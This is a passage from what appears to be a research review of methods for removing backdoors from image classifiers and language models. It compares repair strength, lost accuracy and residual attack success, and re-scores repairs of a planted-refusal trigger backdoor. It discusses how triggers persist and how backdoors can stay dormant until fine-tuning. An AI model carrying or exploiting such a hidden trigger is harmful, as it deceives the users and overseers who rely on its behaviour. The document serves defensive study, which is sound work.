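S is centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure Liu and colleagues used to find critical layers. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. If S in a layer is 0.8 for the repaired network and 0.3 for the clean one, that layer contributes 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. Feature shift tuning had a notably high coefficient despite its low ASR. Zhu and colleagues suggest that resetting the final classifier mainly cuts the backdoor's link to the output and leaves the backdoor in earlier layers. However, some of the similarity may be inherited, because the repaired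 network started from the backdoored network's weights and the clean network did not. A network repaired with the real trigger would be a fairer comparison.

A more direct experiment would freeze the repaired layers and retrain only the others on a few triggered examples. If the backdoor returns faster than it forms in a clean network with the same layers frozen, the layers that the repair left unchanged can rebuild it. None of these studies reports this test.

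### Checks for a claim of removal

A low ASR is the minimum. A researcher who claims to have removed a backdoor should also run these checks:

- Fine-tune the repaired model on harmless data, as a user might, and measure ASR along the way. Some pruned classifiers fail this check completely, and attackers can design backdoors that stay dormant until fine-tuning awakens them.
- Retrain it on a few triggered examples, next to a clean model with the same architecture and data. The comparison is informative only until the clean model has learned the backdoor as well.
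- Try variants of the trigger, such as new positions, sizes or wordings, and search for optimised ones. Run the same search on a clean model and report the difference between the two success rates.
- Measure how much of the trigger's effect on internal activity remains in every layer, including those the repair did not touch. A probe that can still detect the trigger isn't proof of a backdoor, since it might do so in a clean model too.
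- Mix the repaired weights with the backdoored ones and see how soon ASR rises. This needs no training.

All of these checks require the trigger. A defender who doesn't have it can plant a backdoor in a clean model of the same kind, repair that model in the same way, and run the checks on it. A failure would be a good reason to distrust the repair method, but a pass would not prove that the method had removed the attacker's backdoor, which might use different layers.

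## How much normal performance does a targeted repair cost?

Almost every repair has a setting that controls its strength. A defender can prune more neurons, take larger training steps, subtract more of a direction or edit more layers. A stronger repair usually removes more of the backdoor but also reduces normal performance more, so the drop in performance depends on how much of the backdoor the method has to remove.

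### The trade-off curve

A researcher can run one method at many strengths and plot attack success rate (ASR) against clean accuracy to get a trade-off curve. In the invented example below, a network starts with an ASR of 98% and a clean accuracy of 94%. Each row shows the clean accuracy remaining after each of two methods lowers ASR to the same level.

| ASR after repair | Accuracy with method A | Accuracy with method B |
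|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| 30% | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| 3% | 82.0% | 91.0% |

Method A is better by 1.5 points at an ASR of 30%, but method B is better by 9 points at an ASR of 3%. Comparing them at only one of these levels would miss this reversal.

Papers often run each method at its default setting, so the accuracies they report may correspond to different attack success rates (ASRs). For example, method A might have 93.5% accuracy and a 30% ASR at its default, while method B has 91% accuracy and a 3% ASR. B would then appear to trade accuracy for a lower ASR, but the results table would omit that A's accuracy would fall to 82% if A were tuned to match B's ASR.

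Real curves can have cliffs like A's. When Li and colleagues damped feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-8B, lowering the damping factor from 0.1 to 0.01 barely reduced ASR but left the model hardly able to program.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure accuracy but not ASR, and so has to choose the repair strength by how much accuracy is lost. For example, BackdoorBench's rule for adversarial neuron pruning stops at a loss of two points. In the example, a two-point limit leaves method B with an ASR of 30% and method A with one between 10% and 30%. With a three-point limit, B's ASR falls to 3% and A's only to 10%. Which method is better therefore depends on the limit, which the defender has to set without being able to measure the resulting ASR.

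### Re-scoring two repairs of a language model

Judging the trade-off between removing a backdoor and preserving normal performance requires reliable measurements of both. Yu and colleagues counted the "Current year: 2024" backdoor as successful only if the answer contained the exact planted refusal, and they did not report how their repairs affected ordinary answers. A reviewer of an earlier submission of their paper objected that anyone can reduce the attack success rate to zero if the model no longer has to be useful.

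In May 2026, an independent researcher used Yu and colleagues' code to repeat both of their repairs on the same two chat models. The tests used 256 prompts that had not been used to plant the backdoor. By the original measure, zeroing attention heads gave results close to the published ones for Llama and somewhat better ones for Qwen.

| Heads zeroed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
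| Llama-2-7B, ASR | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ASR | 99.2% | 99.2% | 84.4% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 74.2% |

The researcher then sorted every answer into one of four categories:

- Good: an appropriate and accurate answer.
- Strange: an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or a small typing error.
- Wrong: an answer that is false, misses the question or ignores part of the instruction.
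- Refused: an explicit refusal or an excuse for not answering.

Gemini 3 Flash sorted the answers, and the researcher labelled 280 of them by hand as a check. The two sets of labels agreed on 256. The researcher reread the other 24 and attributed 13 errors to Gemini and 11 to the manual labels, so Gemini was about 95% accurate and the manual labels about 96%. This is reassuring, but the person who labelled the answers also settled the disagreements, after reading Gemini's reasoning, and the check would have missed any mistakes common to both.

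Under the new categories, the result for Llama almost disappeared. Zeroing 32 heads had seemed to remove about 30% of the backdoor, but the model still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts, so the true figure was about 1%. Many of the refusals were only worded differently. In 58 of the 256 answers, for instance, the model wrote some version of "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Zeroing more heads in Qwen produced more good answers, but also more wrong ones.

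In both models, every setting that weakened the backdoor also harmed performance on ordinary prompts, which lack the trigger. As more heads were zeroed, the models gave more wrong answers and began to refuse harmless requests. In Qwen this decline started at two heads, but the backdoor did not weaken noticeably until four. In Llama only the 32-head setting had any effect on the backdoor. Zeroing a single head slightly improved Qwen's ordinary answers, possibly because the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor had used poor data and that head carried some of the harm. The researcher has little confidence in this explanation.

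### A measure based on good answers

Subtracting a backdoor vector had looked much more successful than zeroing heads, with an apparent removal of 95% in Llama and 75% in Qwen. To re-score it, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers to triggered prompts after repair) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

The denominator matters because these models don't answer every ordinary prompt well. Without the trigger, Llama gave good answers to 65.63% of the prompts, or 168 of 256. With the trigger and the vector subtracted at the best layer, it gave good answers to 30.47%, or 78. The behavioural ASR is therefore

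1 − 30.47 / 65.63 = 53.6%

Before the repair it was 100%, so the subtraction restored about 46% of the good answers that the trigger had taken away.

| Model | Good answers expected | Good answers after repair | Behavioural ASR before | Behavioural ASR after | Apparent removal, original measure | Removal, behavioural measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.6% | 30.5% | 100% | 53.6% | 95% | 46% |
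| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.8% | 20.7% | 99.5% | 72.0% | 75% | 28% |

The best layer to edit also depended on the measure. In Llama, the planted phrase was rarest when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20, but good answers were most common at layer 11. Moving from layer 20 to layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals. This implies that at layer 20 the model answered only about 3% of triggered prompts well, even though the original ASR there was below 5%. In 69.5% of cases at layer 20, it replied "Sorry. I can not help with that." The refusal may already be determined by layer 20, so that an edit there changes only the wording.

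The behavioural measure also has weaknesses. It counts an answer with one typing error as a failure, and it misses cases where the trigger replaces an answer that would have been wrong anyway. It also leaves out damage to answers on ordinary prompts, which the researcher tested for zeroed heads but not for the vector. One person did the whole re-evaluation, on two models of about seven billion parameters with one kind of backdoor. A planted refusal is unusually easy to reword, so exact matching may be less misleading for a backdoor that inserts a fixed secret key into code. Even so, the re-evaluation is strong evidence that Yu and colleagues' figures for this backdoor overstate the repair.

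### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Many repair papers measure lost ability with multiple-choice tests, which take little compute and are easy to score. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), found that such tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters by steering the models' activity along chosen directions.

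One steering direction came from a probe built on six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't normally have the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the model. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the study didn't test permanent repair, but removing a direction from the weights could cause similar damage.

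Written answers are more fragile because small disturbances can build up over many tokens. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the right letter a higher probability than the other three. A written answer may need 200 tokens, each of which depends on those before it. If an edit gave every token a 1% chance of going wrong, a one-token answer would be right 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer would be free of errors only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of the time. This exaggerates the gap, since models can recover from a bad token.

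The same concern applies to abilities that no general benchmark covers. Lost refusals are an example, which is why NEEDLE protects them separately.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme held a repair competition. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran them on hidden models, some backdoored and some clean. The score was fidelity, the product of ASR removed and ordinary performance kept. Clean models have no backdoor to remove, so Reese and colleagues set their ASR factor to 1 and scored only the performance kept.

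The table lists the seven entries on the language-model leaderboard, from October to December 2024. Ordinary performance is the MMLU score, where random guessing scores about 25%.

| ASR after repair | MMLU, backdoored models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.3% | 57.9% | 57.6% | 0.52 |
| 58.6% | 53.4% | 51.0% | 0.51 |
| 76.1% | 59.1% | 59.0% | 0.45 |
| 77.3% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 0.45 |
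| 75.5% | 55.5% | 55.3% | 0.42 |
| 40.5% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 0.30 |
| 58.3% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 0.22 |

A repair can severely damage a model's normal performance without removing the backdoor. The best entry left two-thirds of attacks working. The entry with the lowest ASR reduced MMLU accuracy to chance, but the trigger still worked 40% of the time. In the last row, the models had no measurable knowledge left, and the trigger still worked in more than half of cases.

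A fidelity of 0.52 is also probably only a small improvement over leaving the models unchanged. The leaderboard's separate averages for backdoored, clean and all models imply that about 57% of the models had a backdoor. A program that changed nothing would score 0 on those and 1 on the rest, for an average of about 0.43. The published scores are consistent with this estimate, with a starting ASR of about 80%. If this estimate is right, the best entry scored only 0.09 higher than a program that changed nothing, and three of the seven entries scored lower than that program.

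The results for image classifiers were far better, but the best method, PSMA, is a separate network that inspects the classifier's internal activity on each picture rather than repairing its weights. The developers trained it on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and gave it 300 clean pictures for reference. One version rejects suspicious pictures, and another replaces the classifier's activity with corrected values.

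| Method | ASR | Accuracy, backdoored networks | Accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Elsewhere in the same report, Reese and colleagues give the last fidelity as 0.94. The pruning was a simple baseline and does not represent the best repairs. PSMA also had the advantage of learning from many road-sign classifiers with known patch triggers, which most defenders could not collect. Still, pruning left the clean networks with only 51% accuracy, which shows the risk of repairing a network that may be healthy. Fu and Gao's projection also damaged clean adapters.

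### The clean data used for the repair

The loss in normal performance after a repair also depends on where the defender's clean data came from. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, repaired the same classifiers with several kinds of data, each 5% the size of the original training set. The table covers a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor. "Reserved" pictures come from the original dataset, but the network never trained on them. "External" pictures come from ImageNet, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 pictures. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR.

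| Method | Reserved | Changed brightness | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 89.0%, 1.3% | 86.9%, 0.3% | 88.4%, 0.5% | 82.7%, 0% |
| NPD | 87.9%, 0.2% | 87.6%, 0.4% | 87.3%, 1.0% | 84.3%, 0.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.7%, 1.9% | 88.2%, 1.6% | 86.2%, 3.2% | 76.4%, 1.7% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2%, 1.2% | 89.7%, 1.6% | 87.8%, 0.8% | 79.7%, 0.8% |
| Feature shift tuning | 86.5%, 0.2% | 86.3%, 0.5% | 85.0%, 0.3% | 77.6%, 0.3% |
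| SAU | 86.8%, 0.7% | 87.6%, 1.7% | 88.5%, 0.4% | 79.9%, 0.8% |

NPD adds one small layer to the network and trains only that layer. SAU fine-tunes the network on pictures altered to imitate triggered ones. Every method removed this backdoor with every kind of data, so the results differ almost entirely in accuracy.

Switching from reserved to external pictures lowered plain fine-tuning's accuracy by 12.3 points and its ASR by only 0.2 points. The external data therefore worsened the trade-off between accuracy and ASR rather than just making the repair stronger. NPD and pruning, which change little in the network, lost 3.5 and 6.3 points of accuracy from the switch, while the four methods that fine-tune the network lost between 6.9 and 12.3. Wei and colleagues report the same contrast across their wider set of attacks, though they describe the difference in sensitivity as slight.

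Data from the original training set preserve accuracy best, but they can fail to remove the backdoor. Wei and colleagues tested this with clean pictures from the poisoned training set, assuming perfect knowledge of which ones were clean. Plain fine-tuning on these pictures worked poorly against the blended attack, and it worked better on data the network had not seen. They suggest that unfamiliar pictures move the weights further from their backdoored starting point. A network already classifies its own training pictures well, so retraining on them changes its weights little.

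Their remedy, guided input calibration, adjusts the pictures before the repair. For each picture x with label y, the defender finds a small change ε that makes the backdoored network f more confident in the correct label:

minimise L(f(x + ε), y), with every entry of ε between −0.1 and 0.1

L is the usual classification loss. The network responds to the adjusted picture more as it does to the pictures it was trained on. With external data, the adjustment raised accuracy from 76.4% to 85.1% after plain fine-tuning, and from 79.7% to 87.0% after FT-SAM. It improved accuracy for all six methods on all four kinds of data, and the attack success rate (ASR) never rose by more than one point.

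A backdoored network could guide the adjustment toward the trigger. If x shows an airplane and "airplane" is the attacker's target, adding something like the trigger would also make the network more confident. Wei and colleagues limit the size of ε for this reason, and report that the adjusted pictures do not resemble poisoned ones.

Calibration can't make up for data that are very different from the original. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic pictures left a patch-backdoored network at 15.4% accuracy, and calibration raised this only to 39.6%. Mismatched data also weakened PSMA, which changes no weights. Replacing its usual reference pictures with ones from another domain raised ASR from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy on backdoored networks from 97% to 90%.

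### Does targeting layers lower the cost?

Very few experiments compare repairing selected layers with repairing the whole network on the same model and attack. The rank-one edit for image classifiers barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example, but it was compared with fine-tuning that also changed only one layer. Comparisons between papers don't help, because the starting networks, triggers and clean data all differ.

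The two versions of NEEDLE tested on Gemma's insult backdoor give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in which layers they edit. Leaving the first 11 layers unedited avoided nearly all the loss of general capability but made the repair slightly weaker. It also led to more harmful answers than editing every layer did, so the better version depends on whether the defender cares more about general capability or about avoiding harmful answers. Choosing the boundary in ProtoPurify involves a similar trade-off.

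A smaller loss of accuracy can also mean that the repair did very little. At low poisoning rates, Min and colleagues kept about two points more accuracy by retraining only the final classifier than by retraining the whole network, but only because the repair barely weakened the backdoor.

A fair test would compare accuracy at equal ASR, and the results of Wei and colleagues allow this. With reserved pictures, NPD and feature shift tuning both left an ASR of 0.2%. NPD, which trains one added layer, kept 87.9% accuracy, and feature shift tuning, which trains the whole network, kept 86.5%. With external pictures, both methods left an ASR below 0.5%, and the accuracy gap grew to 6.8 points. However, FT-SAM, which also trains the whole network, kept 90.2% accuracy with reserved pictures, at an ASR of 1.2%. A defender with good data who can accept that ASR would do better with FT-SAM.

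These comparisons suggest that leaving some layers unchanged reduces the loss of normal performance, especially when the defender's data are poor. However, they involve only a few networks and attacks, and most compare repairs that removed different amounts of the backdoor. They also provide little support for choosing layers by attribution, because NPD's added layer does not depend on finding where the backdoor is, and NEEDLE's benefit came from sparing the early layers. Changing fewer weights might have preserved as much performance wherever those weights were. To find out, researchers would have to repair the same number of randomly chosen layers and compare the results at the same ASR, much as Wang and Veitch tested random sets of attention heads.
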